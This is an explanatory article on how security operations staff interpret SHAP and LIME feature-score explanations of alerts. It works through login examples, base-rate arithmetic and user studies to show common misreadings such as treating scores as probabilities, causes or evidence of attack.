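# How security staff read and misread feature-level explanations of AI decisions

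## What does a feature-level justification tell a security analyst?

A feature-level justification accompanies an automated decision and lists or charts the inputs that raised or lowered the system's score for the case. A tool that checks logins might give one login a risk score of 0.70, flag it, and show "new country +0.37, failed logins +0.32, managed device −0.08" underneath. Machine-learning practitioners call each input a *feature*. The number beside it, its *feature score*, is how much of the difference between this login's risk score and the average risk score the method attributes to that feature. Decisions about files, emails and payments can come with the same kind of list.

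Developers attach the lists because the models behind such scores are usually too complex for anyone to follow step by step. The numbers have exact mathematical definitions, but a person can use the list every day without having seen the definitions. That person may then *misread* an explanation, which here means drawing a conclusion it does not support. Spotting a misreading requires knowing something about who reads the lists and knowing fairly exactly what the numbers measure.

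### From alert to decision

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems and decides which alerts need action. Most SOCs split the work into three tiers, according to *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), a survey and interview study of SOC staff. Tier 1 analysts check whether each incoming alert is valid, judge how severe it is, and either dismiss it or escalate it. Tier 2 analysts respond to incidents by investigating the cases that Tier 1 escalates and piecing together evidence from several systems. Tier 3 analysts hunt for threats without waiting for an alert, do forensic work and refine the detection rules.

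The same paper follows one invented case through the tiers. A user's VPN login (a remote connection into the company network) fails twice from an outside address and succeeds half a minute later. Within two minutes, the monitoring software warns of a large data transfer from the same address to an internal machine. Tier 1 has to decide whether the user mistyped the password or someone else stole it. Tier 2 compares the firewall logs with other records and checks whether the address belongs to a known attack campaign. Tier 3 examines the internal machine and updates the rules and models that should catch the next attempt.

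Software has usually processed an alert several times before a Tier 1 analyst sees it. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. Detection tools raise alerts from raw activity records, a filter removes probable false alarms, a ranking step orders the rest, and a correlation step groups alerts that seem to belong to one incident. The analyst works through what remains. Any of these steps can use a model, so two risk scores on the same screen may come from different models doing different jobs. An alert that the filter removes never enters the queue, so analysts don't normally read the reasons for removing it.

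Analysts are short of time at every step. Rastogi and colleagues cite an average of 3,832 alerts per SOC per day, of which analysts ignore 62%. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

Some security systems act before an analyst reviews the decision. Microsoft Entra ID Protection uses machine learning to grade risky sign-ins as low, medium or high, and an organisation can set policies that require a second proof of identity or a new password at a chosen level. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Pandey, Singh and Pathak, 2026) describes a research design with numeric thresholds. The system scores a cloud session on features such as the reputation of its internet address, recent failed logins and the trustworthiness of the device. The session continues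 if the score is below 50, the user must pass a further identity check if it is from 50 to just under 80, and the system restricts the session if it is 80 or above. Each decision includes a list of feature scores for later audit. Pandey and colleagues tested the system only on synthetic records, so their results are little evidence of how it would perform in a real company. In systems of this kind, the analyst reads the justification after the software has acted and must decide whether to reverse the action.

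It is hard to say how many SOCs show such lists. Rastogi and colleagues describe real deployments of explainable AI in SOCs as rare. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC practitioners in 17 organisations, cites earlier research with practitioners that found low adoption of machine learning in general. That research attributed the low adoption to unreliable alarms and to models that nobody can test well enough for high-security use.

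### Other readers, and two kinds of knowledge

Fraud analysts do a job close to Tier 1 work. They review payments or applications that a model has scored and decide one case after another under time pressure. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, built their experiment on a screen that mirrors professional fraud tools. It shows the model's score, where that score ranks among other cases, a bar chart of feature scores, and short written reasons that software derives from them. The analyst then marks the case as risk or no risk.

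Managers also read justifications, such as when a team escalates an incident to leadership. A manager may see the feature list in a summary, without the logs the analyst had open. Ndichu and colleagues note documented disagreement between analysts and managers over priorities and how well the tools work, so the two groups may interpret the same justification differently.

A Tier 2 analyst who takes over an escalated case inherits the feature list and a colleague's verdict. If the list was saved at the start of the case, it may explain an outdated score, because the risk level can change while the case is open. Microsoft, for example, runs some of its detections only after the sign-in, and these can take up to 48 hours to appear in the reports.

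Developers read the lists to learn about the model, whereas analysts want to learn about the case. *SoK* (2022), a review of explainability in security analytics, gives the example of a developer who inspects a malware detector's explanations to see whether the detector relies on real signs of malware or on accidental patterns in its training data. In the review's account, analysts would use the same explanations to avoid trusting the model blindly and to help them judge a threat.

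These readers differ in two kinds of knowledge. *Machine-learning knowledge* is training in how people build models and how models compute their outputs. *Security knowledge* is training or experience in judging attacks, logs and alerts. A person can have either without the other. A data scientist may know how a method arrived at +0.37 for "new country" without knowing that attackers often rent servers in the victim's own country. A Tier 2 analyst with ten years of experience may know that about attackers but not know what the 0.37 is a share of. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues asked their participants separately about their familiarity with the subject area, with machine learning and with Shapley values, the mathematics behind many of these lists.

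In the original argument for feature lists, *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced the LIME method, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) imagine a model that predicts flu. The explanation shows a doctor that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor then uses medical knowledge to accept or reject the prediction. This assumes that the doctor knows medicine and also understands what the weights mean. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin acknowledge that what counts as interpretable depends on the audience. They suggest that laypeople may be comfortable with a small number of weighted features, but people can be comfortable with a list and still misread it.

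### How SHAP divides a risk score

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, a method for computing feature scores, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from 1950s game theory for dividing a sum among players who earned it together. The players are the features, and the sum is the difference between one case's risk score and the average risk score.

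Applying the rule requires the model's output when only some features are known, but most models cannot run with inputs missing. SHAP therefore fills the gaps from *background data*, a set of other cases such as last month's logins. If only a login's country is treated as known, SHAP keeps that country, takes the number of failed attempts and the device type from a background login, and runs the model on the combination. It repeats this for many background logins and averages the scores. This average is $v(S)$, where $S$ is the group of known features. When no features are known, $v(\varnothing)$ is the model's average score over the background data.

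The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $S$ runs through every group of features that leaves out $i$, including the empty group. The square bracket holds the change in the average score when feature $i$ joins the features already known.

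When the features are revealed one at a time, the average score moves by some amount as feature $i$ appears. The formula takes the mean of that movement over every possible order, and the fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The averaging is necessary because, in most models, how much a feature moves the score depends on which features are already known.

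In any single order, the movements start at the average score and end at the case's actual score, so they must add up to the difference. The mean over all orders has the same property:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - v(\varnothing)$$

with $f(x)$ the risk score of the case. Lundberg and Lee call this *local accuracy*; other writers say *completeness* or *efficiency*. They also prove that, once $v$ is fixed, the Shapley value is the only additive division of the score that satisfies this rule together with two other reasonable conditions. One is that a missing feature gets no credit. The other is that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

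### One login, worked through

Take an invented login with three features: it comes from a new country (A), it follows several failed logins (B), and it uses a device that the company manages (C). The model gives it a risk score of 0.70. Averaging over background data produces these values:

| Known features | Average risk score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| A | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 |
| C | 0.05 |
| A, B | 0.80 |
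| A, C | 0.20 |
| B, C | 0.15 |
| A, B, C | 0.70 |

The new-country feature, A, can be added to four groups: no other features, B alone, C alone, or B and C together. Three features can be ordered in six ways. A comes first in two of these orders, second after B in one, second after C in one, and last in two, so the weights for the four groups are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

| Known before A | Score without A | Score with A | Change | Weight | Weighted change |
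|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 | 1/3 | 0.067 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.80 | +0.55 | 1/6 | 0.092 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.20 | +0.15 | 1/6 | 0.025 |
| B, C | 0.15 | 0.70 | +0.55 | 1/3 | 0.183 |

The last column adds up to 0.367, the feature score for the new country. The same procedure gives +0.317 for the failed logins and −0.083 for the managed device. The three scores add up to 0.60, the difference between the average of 0.10 and this login's 0.70.

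Feature A's score of 0.367 is the mean of changes that range from 0.15 to 0.55, and equals none of them. Much of that spread comes from how A and B interact. In this imaginary model, the new country alone raises the average by 0.20 and the failed logins alone raise it by 0.15, but together they raise it by 0.70, twice the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value splits the extra 0.35 evenly between the two features. An analyst who sees only the three final numbers cannot tell that the features interact, because a model that simply added three fixed amounts could produce the same list.

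### Background data

The starting value of 0.10 depends on the background data as well as on the model. Suppose the vendor had used only logins that an earlier rule had flagged, and that these averaged 0.55. The login's score would still be 0.70, but only 0.15 would be left to divide among the features. If most of the flagged logins also followed failed attempts, the failed attempts would no longer set this login apart, and their feature score could shrink towards zero. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a mathematical survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that every such score is relative to a reference and that no method is free of assumptions. They want anyone who reports feature scores to report the reference too. On a security dashboard, that would mean stating which logins the current one is compared with.

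A second choice is how to fill in the background values. Company laptops, for example, may seldom log in from new countries. If SHAP keeps "new country" and draws the device type independently, the model has to score many combinations that almost never occur. The alternative is to draw the device type only from logins that also came from a new country, which preserves the pattern in the data but is harder to estimate. The two approaches are guaranteed to agree only when the features are statistically independent, and login features rarely are. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the second approach but assume independence to make computation practical, which results in the first. There are more versions, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed their participants eight.

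Sampling also adds some noise. Three features need only eight averages, but thirty would need more than a billion, so general-purpose SHAP software works from samples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP with fresh samples of 100 background cases while keeping the model and the case the same. For one refused loan, the first run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. The second run had an entirely different top three: savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. They chose this case as an illustration, but they found unstable rankings across several datasets and models, even where the model was highly confident. Their data concerned income, credit and diabetes, so they did not test how far a login model's list would shift between runs. The mechanism would be the same, though, and a vendor could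 check the shift in an afternoon by running the explanation five times.

### LIME

LIME produces a similar-looking list in a different way. It creates many altered copies of the case, for instance by removing some features, and has the model score each one. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original and keeping only a handful of features. The analyst sees the weights in that sum. Ribeiro and colleagues intend the sum to describe the model only in the neighbourhood of one case, and they warn that a faithful explanation of this form may not exist if the model bends sharply even there. The result also depends on which copies the method happened to draw. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty. LIME's weights need not add up to the risk score minus the average. In the login example, a straight-line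 fit to the eight average scores, counting each equally, gives +0.3625, +0.3125 and −0.0875, which add up to 0.5875 instead of 0.60. (LIME would weight the combinations unequally, so its own figures would differ from these too.) The ranking stays the same here, but on real models it often changes. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical order.

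### What the list leaves open

A SHAP list shows an analyst how much each input contributed to the model's score for a case, compared with a particular set of other cases. Feature-level explanations like this can expose a model that relies on irrelevant inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier with 94% accuracy that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity partly by the word "Posting", which came from the message headers. Anyone who knows the subject can see that this word is not a valid reason for the classification. A SOC analyst might similarly notice that a malware detector relies on a file's name.

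A feature-level explanation doesn't establish whether there is an attack. The feature scores add up to the model's output whether or not that output is right. A risk score of 0.70 also doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance of an attack; someone would have to check it against the outcomes of past cases. When attacks are rare, even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms. At the rate of 0.01% that Ndichu and colleagues cite, 100,000 alerts contain about 10 that belong to an attack. A model that catches all 10 and wrongly flags only 1% of the others produces roughly 1,000 false alarms. Only about one flagged alert in a hundred is then real, although every one of them could come with a sensible list of reasons.

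The list of feature scores also doesn't show what caused the event. "New country +0.367" fits a stolen password, a business trip, or an employee whose internet traffic leaves through a foreign server. Sarpong and Commey write that mistaking feature scores for causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes work. They explain that most scoring methods measure associations relative to a reference, and that the results are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and the data rarely meet.

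The analyst's next step depends on facts outside the model. Microsoft's *How To* guide on investigating risky users tells the analyst to compare the sign-in with the user's past activity, confirm the application, device, location and internet address, and ask the user whether they recognise it, while remembering that an attacker may already control the user's email or chat. If the attacker could impersonate the user, reset the password and pass the identity check, the guide advises blocking the account and cancelling its active sessions. A feature score can suggest where to start looking. But if the analyst learns that the user is at a conference abroad and forgot a new password, the right decision is to leave the account alone, even though every feature on the list was accurate.

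*Over-reliance* is accepting the system's decision when it is wrong, as when an analyst locks that user out because the model flagged the login. *Under-reliance* is rejecting the system's decision when it is right, as when an analyst lets a real intruder in because the device was a managed one. *Automation bias* is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence warrants. It can cause over-reliance, but a tired analyst with two minutes per alert can over-rely on the system without it. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that Tier 1 staff could blindly trust an official-looking explanation they do not fully understand, while Tier 3 experts could ignore good advice because its explanation looks too simple. This is still a hypothesis, which they offer as a reason to fit explanations to roles.

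## Which wrong conclusions do people draw from feature scores?

An analyst who sees "new country +0.367" may misread the number as a probability, as how much the risk score would fall without the new country, or as a sign of what caused the event. The analyst may also treat the top feature as evidence of an attack, assume that anything missing from the list is harmless, or accept the alert because the list looks convincing. SHAP's calculation supports none of these six conclusions. Researchers have shown why the conclusions are wrong more clearly than they have shown how often SOC analysts draw them. The most careful test of how readily people read too much into an explanation used members of the public.

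### A test of over-interpretation

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 crowd workers in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. Participants read about a model that uses measurements such as glucose and body mass index to classify people as being at high or low risk of a chronic disease. About half read about a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum, and the rest read about a decision tree, which works through a series of yes-or-no questions.

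Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different disease and patient: the model itself, written as an equation or a tree; a plot of how the prediction changes as two measurements vary; a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to differ for the system to decide otherwise; and a bar chart of feature importance. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. They could judge one statement from the explanation but not the other, for which the correct answer was always "cannot infer". With the bar chart, that second statement claimed that higher body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. Participants could not infer this because the bars showed how heavily the model relies on each measurement, but not whether higher values raise or lower the risk.

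When an explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants were right 85% of the time with the plot, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. When it didn't, they did best with counterfactuals but were still right only 39% of the time. The study's regression coefficients imply a figure of roughly 20% for the bar chart, below the 33% expected from picking one of the three answers at random. Most people therefore drew a definite conclusion that the chart could not support. Participants over-read the plot and the bar chart most, even though they understood those two best.

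Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. On statements that could be judged from the explanation, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who did not. But on the unanswerable statement about the bar chart, people who read too much into the chart were more confident than those who noticed that it lacked the needed information. Doing well on the answerable statements did not predict doing well on the unanswerable one.

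Some of these mistakes may come from reluctance to choose an answer that looks like giving up. Participants picked "cannot infer" an average of 1.9 times out of eight, although it was right four times. The 20% is also not an error rate for SHAP lists, because the bar chart ranked features for the whole model, while a SHAP list covers one case and has plus and minus signs. But Xuan and colleagues used models simple enough for the explanations to be exact, so the mistakes came from how participants read them.

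### Probability and confidence

Readers might mistake a feature score for a probability. If the screen shows a risk score of 0.70 with "new country +0.367" below it, they might conclude that there is a 37% chance of an attack, or that the model is 37% sure about the country. Both numbers are decimals between zero and one, and the screen is about risk. But the managed device's feature score is −0.083, and a probability can't be negative. The three feature scores also add up to 0.60 rather than 1, and they would change if the vendor picked different background logins, even though the login and the model stayed the same.

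With real models, feature scores can be too large for this reading to be possible. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, compared SHAP with a logic-based method on attack alerts from three sets of mobile-network data. Some of their SHAP feature scores reached 8.28. Their detector was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. By default, SHAP software explains the raw output of such a model in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, which would account for values above 1. On this scale, a feature score of +2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. It raises a detector's score of 1% to about 7%, but a score of 50% to 88%, so the same feature score can mean a rise of 6 percentage points or 38.

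Specialists also make the mistake of describing feature scores as probabilities. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani write that a very low SHAP value signifies "a small likelihood of the relevance of a feature". SHAP doesn't compute that likelihood; a value near zero means that the feature moved this case's score little on average. Security dashboards can make this mistake easier by showing both feature attributions and confidence scores. The sample dashboards in the survey by Rastogi and colleagues included both. One SOC manager they interviewed said a confidence figure would mean more with some context about "how that percentage was generated". It is also useful to ask how a feature score was generated.

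### The risk score and the chance of an attack

The risk score itself need not be a probability either. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 logins are malicious, and that a model sorts them like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All logins | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

The model catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless logins. Yet only 9 of its 109 alerts are real, or 8%. Anyone who hears "90%" and expects nine real alerts in ten has confused the share of attacks that the model flags with the share of flagged logins that are attacks. Bayes' rule connects the two:

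$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{attack})\,P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{flag})} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.0109} \approx 0.08$$

Suppose also that the tool flags every login with a risk score of 0.50 or more. If the scores were probabilities, at least half of the flagged logins would be attacks in the long run. Only 8% are, so the scores above the threshold are, on average, far too high to be probabilities.

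Laboratory results can hide this problem because laboratory data contain so many attacks. One of the datasets that Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani used covers attacks on the control signals of mobile networks. Its test portion has 4,846 malicious records and only 186 harmless ones. The model flagged 4,842 of the malicious records and 34 of the harmless ones, so over 99% of its alerts were real. But 34 out of 186 is a false-alarm rate of 18%. With the same error rates on a network where one record in a thousand is malicious, only about one alert in 180 would be real. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani were not trying to measure detection, and they acknowledge that the datasets contain far more attacks than real traffic does. Also, 186 harmless records are too few to estimate any rate reliably. Still, an analyst who had read only the headline accuracy would have little idea how many alerts in the queue would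 be real.

### Removing a feature

Suppose the analyst learns that the "new country" is only the exit point of a company VPN and wants to discount it. When SHAP treats the country as unknown and averages over background logins, the score for this login falls by 0.55, from 0.70 to 0.15. The obvious method, subtracting the country's feature score, gives 0.70 − 0.367 = 0.333 instead. If the tool raised alerts at 0.30, this alert would stay open at the subtracted score but close at the averaged one.

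| Feature | Feature score | Score with the feature averaged out | Change from 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New country | +0.367 | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Failed logins | +0.317 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| Managed device | −0.083 | 0.80 | +0.10 |

The drops in the risk score from removing the country and from removing the failed logins, each on its own, add up to 1.05, which is more than the whole score. This happens because removing either feature also removes their joint effect, which SHAP splits between them. Subtracting a feature's SHAP value from the score would give the score without that feature only if there were no joint effect.

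People can also read "without the new country" in different ways. The analyst probably wants to know what the score would have been if the user had logged in from home, which requires entering the home country and running the model again. A developer might instead mean a new model trained without any country data, which could pick up much of the same signal from the browser's time zone. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani describe the Shapley formula in the developer's sense, with a separate model trained for each group of features, but the SHAP software they ran, TreeExplainer, uses a single trained model. An analyst who relied on their formula would therefore misunderstand what the numbers in their charts measure.

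### Causes

An incident report might name "unusual login location" as the root cause because it had the highest feature score. If a thief stole the password and guessed at the username from abroad, the theft explains both the foreign location and the failed attempts. Blocking logins from that country would lower the risk score of the next attempt, but the thief would still have a working password.

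A weaker claim is that the new country caused the high *score*. This is often true, but it depends on how the software fills in unknown features. *Interventional* SHAP draws them independently of the known ones, while *conditional* SHAP draws them only from cases that match the known ones.

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Take a model whose output $g(U)$ depends only on the login's country, $U$. The data also contain the browser's time zone, $R$, which the model ignores. For a login with time zone $r$, the time zone's feature score is

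$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(U) \mid R=r] - \mathbb{E}[g(U)]\bigr)$$

The first term in the bracket is the model's average score for logins with this time zone, and the second is its average for all logins. If those averages are 0.50 and 0.10, the time zone gets +0.20. For a login that scores 0.70, the country then gets only +0.40, and an analyst would see two reasons for the score when the model used only the country. At another company, the same time zone might belong mostly to long-standing remote staff, whose logins average 0.04, and it would get −0.03. The time zone would then appear to lower the score instead of raising it, even though the model and the login are the same and the model ignores the time zone.

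Interventional SHAP gives zero to a feature the model ignores, but it can test the model on unrealistic inputs. A Windows program's features all come from one file and vary together. Mohseni and colleagues prove that filling in some of them from other files produces combinations that are not distributed like real programs. For example, the model might have to score one file's byte statistics with another file's header, a mixture it was not trained to handle. They also argue more broadly that SHAP divides the score according to a game that somebody has set up by choosing which features are the players, what the background data are and how to fill the gaps. SHAP's mathematical guarantees cover how the score is divided, but they don't establish that the game is related to how malware behaves.

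They then looked for these conditions in three collections of Windows programs, EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS. The feature groups were clearly dependent. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, for example, measures of byte frequency, text strings and byte randomness rose and fell together. In a second test, they added exact copies of existing features to EMBER-2018. In theory, $m$ features with identical information should each receive $1/m$ of the credit. When they paired 20 features with one copy each, the originals' total credit fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5%, compared with the predicted 50%. Detection performance did not change. With up to 100 copies, the average loss was about 45% for LightGBM models and 38% for XGBoost models, and the XGBoost results varied widely between feature groups.

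The experiment is harder to interpret than the proof. Mohseni and colleagues attribute XGBoost's erratic results to the way it chooses among identical columns when it builds its trees. That can happen only if the copies are present during training, so some of the importance may have shifted because the retrained model really did use the copies. The result does show that a vendor can halve a feature's apparent importance by adding a redundant column, without making the detector better or worse. Nobody read the explanations in this study, so it contains no evidence about how often analysts would be misled.

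### Evidence of malice

Staff can mistake the top feature for the strongest evidence of an attack. In the table of 10,000 logins, suppose that "new country" heads the list for 8 of the 9 real alerts and 60 of the 100 false ones. Of the 68 alerts with that feature on top, 8 are real, so seeing it there raises the chance of an attack from 8% to 12%. The strength of a feature as evidence depends on how much more often it appears in attacks than in false alarms, which the feature score of +0.367 doesn't measure. False alarms have suspicious-looking lists almost by definition, since the listed features are what pushed those cases over the threshold.

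Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani looked at all 37 false alarms that their model raised on 5G-NIDD, a dataset of scans and denial-of-service attacks. SHAP gave high scores to the total number of bytes, the mean packet size, the fragmentation offset (a packet fragment's position in the original message) and the time-to-live value (a counter that limits how far a packet can travel). The same four features also had high scores in some of the real attacks, but the false alarms lacked the accompanying pattern in features such as the timing of the connection handshake. They suggest that an expert could use this difference to move probable false alarms down the queue. That seems worth trying, but they found the pattern in a small set of cases whose true labels they already knew.

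In their results, the flow sequence number ("Seq"), which numbers the recorded connections, had high average SHAP scores for every type of attack in 5G-NIDD. They count it among the features that are highly relevant for distinguishing malicious activity. But if the number mostly reflects the order in which the laboratory captured its traffic, the model may partly have learned when the researchers ran their attacks. The high score would then describe the model accurately, but the feature would be worthless as evidence on a live network. An analyst would have to know what "Seq" stands for to suspect this problem.

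An explanation method can assign a feature score to an address, but the person describing that score can also add a suspicion that the data do not support. Rastogi and colleagues illustrate several explanation methods with a single log line, in which someone fails to log in as "admin" from the address 192.168.3.45. In describing what the methods would highlight, they call the address "rare" in one place and "suspicious" in another. One log line cannot show that an address is rare. Addresses that begin with 192.168 are also reserved for private networks, so this could be a colleague's computer.

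### Features missing from the list

Analysts may assume that if an explanation doesn't list a feature, the system checked it and found nothing wrong. Often the display only has room for some of the features. The 5G-NIDD model had 92 inputs, and SHAP gave positive scores to between 20 and 25 of them for each alert, so a chart of the top five would leave out at least 15 features that raised the score. Other information is missing because the model never receives it. The model in the login example has only three inputs, and none of them covers what the user did after logging in or whether someone added a forwarding rule to the mailbox. The explanation can't list those facts, however important they are.

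A feature can also have a score of zero because its effects cancel out. Imagine a different model with two inputs, a new country and a night-time login:

| Known features | Average risk score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| night-time | 0.20 |
| new country | 0.60 |
| both | 0.50 |

On its own, the late hour raises the average score by 0.10. Once the country is known, the late hour lowers the average score by 0.10, perhaps because travellers often log in at odd hours. The Shapley value is the mean of these two changes, which is zero. The analyst would see "new country +0.40" and nothing about the time, even though the time affected the score in both cases.

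The logic-based method in the 5G comparison, VoTE-XAI, asks which feature values are enough to guarantee the decision. If $E$ is a set of features with the values $c_i$ that they have in this case, and $d$ is the model's decision, then $E$ is a valid explanation when

$$\bigwedge_{(x_i, c_i) \in E} (x_i = c_i) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = d$$

As long as those features keep their values, the decision stays the same even if the others change. VoTE-XAI starts with all the features and tries removing them one at a time, leaving a feature out only if the rest still guarantee the decision. The result is a *minimal* explanation, meaning that removing any feature from it would lose the guarantee. For example, a new country and several failed attempts would form a minimal explanation if every login with both scored above the alert threshold on any device, and neither feature alone guaranteed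 that.

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani applied both methods to 268 correctly detected attacks. On 5G-NIDD, a minimal explanation contained 6 to 15 features, compared with SHAP's 20 to 25. They counted every positive SHAP score, however small, which makes SHAP's lists longer than the ones a vendor would display. The features at the top of SHAP's rankings also appeared in the logic-based explanations, but the logic-based explanations included other features that SHAP did not rank near the top. For one kind of scan, in which an attacker sends connection requests to find open ports, total bytes appeared in about 92% of the minimal explanations and the time-to-live value of the replies in 97%, yet both had an average SHAP score of about zero.

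They conclude that SHAP can overlook features that matter for security. But the two methods compute different things, so both results can be right. Suppose a login record has a field that would lower the risk score sharply at one particular value, and no background login has ever had that value. SHAP never samples that value and gives the field a score of zero. VoTE-XAI must account for every possible value, so its explanation may have to include the field to guarantee the decision. The disagreement is a reason to doubt that a feature with a score of zero played no part in the decision, but it doesn't prove that SHAP miscalculated.

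A feature's absence from one alert's list is weak evidence that it won't matter in the next alert of the same kind. In the 5G data, the destination port's SHAP score ranged from 0 to 0.46 within a single type of attack on session rules. An analyst who saw a case with a score of 0 would be wrong to conclude that the port is irrelevant to that type of attack.

### A convincing list

A thief who tries several passwords on a stolen company laptop can produce the same three inputs as the employee who forgot a password at a conference in the same foreign country. The model then gives both logins a risk score of 0.70, and SHAP, run with the same settings, gives both the same list of feature scores. The analyst can't tell the two cases apart from the list, because the inputs don't include what distinguishes them.

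People can still find a list like this persuasive, because all three features are plausible signs of trouble and anyone who works in security could turn them into a story. Rastogi and colleagues report that SOC staff were consistently willing to accept the output of explainable AI, even when its predictions were less accurate, if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One analyst said that quickly seeing why the system had flagged something, such as a known malicious domain, "boosts my confidence considerably". These findings come from what people said they would accept in a survey and interviews, and don't show anyone approving a wrong alert. A match with a known malicious domain is also a better reason for confidence than a feature score, because the analyst can look the domain up. A tidy bar chart might make the analyst feel just as confident without giving them anything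 to check.

A more rigorous explanation method does not solve this problem. VoTE-XAI's explanations are provably correct, but Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani make clear that this means correct about the model's behavior. When the model raises a false alarm, the proof shows that the model would flag every other case with the same values for the listed features, including the harmless ones.

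## Do people trained in machine learning read the same explanation differently?

Training in machine learning changes how people read an explanation, but it doesn't reliably stop them from misreading it. In one study, data scientists overlooked errors that were visible in their charts. In another, students of artificial intelligence trusted numbers they couldn't interpret, because they expected to work them out later. Two other studies measured machine-learning experience among online workers drawn from the public and found that it predicted very little. None of the four studies specifically recruited security staff. The data scientists are comparable to the people who build and tune a SOC's models, but the students and online workers are only roughly comparable to analysts.

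### Reading a chart and knowing what it measures

Kaur, Nori and colleagues surveyed 197 people for *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). To take part, people had to rate their own machine-learning experience at 3 or more on a seven-point scale. They saw charts explaining a model that predicts whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. About half saw SHAP charts. The rest saw charts from a *generalised additive model*, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so the chart shows how the model calculates its prediction. Everyone had access to a tutorial.

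Survey participants had to say what the axes of each chart represented. For the chart that explained a single case, the kind an analyst would see under an alert, 5.6% described the score axis accurately. Another 16.4% gave a correct but incomplete description, 23.4% just repeated the axis title, and 54.6% did not understand the chart. People who got it wrong often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers in the data. In a SOC, the first mistake would mean reading "new country +0.367" as the login's risk score.

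Participants also had an easier task, which was to answer four multiple-choice questions about the charts, such as which feature ranked third. People who had used machine learning for longer, or who used it more in their daily work, answered more of these correctly. But a person can find the third-longest bar without knowing what its length means. Kaur and colleagues linked experience only to the multiple-choice answers, not to the descriptions of the axes, so their results don't show that experienced people were more likely to understand the scores.

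More experienced participants also tended to rate the model as less ready to deploy and to be less confident that the model and its explanations were reasonable. The correlation between experience and confidence was −0.17 for the explanations and −0.27 for the model. Experience therefore accounts for only about 3% and 7% of the variation in confidence, although Kaur and colleagues call these relationships strong. They found the relationships in an analysis they had not planned in advance.

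### Explaining away odd results

Before the survey, Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists, machine-learning researchers and interns at a large technology company use the same tools on the same census data. Kaur's team had already interviewed six other practitioners about problems in their everyday work, and built six of those problems into the exercise.

| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Found by |
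|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 10% of high earners had their age replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" stood for the same thing | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two separate features recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary grouping | Weekly working hours came in four wide bands | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A question asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
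| Too few cases to debug | A question asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

The questions pointed participants towards the problems, for example by asking about the relationship between age and income. Participants also got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for wanting more tests. Even so, they found fewer than three of the six problems on average. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

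The altered ages produced a visible spike at 38 in the model's predictions. One participant noticed that 38 had the strongest positive influence on income, admitted not knowing why, and concluded that it "makes sense". Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and wrote "All's good!" But the test used the same altered data, so its agreement with SHAP was not evidence that the ages were right.

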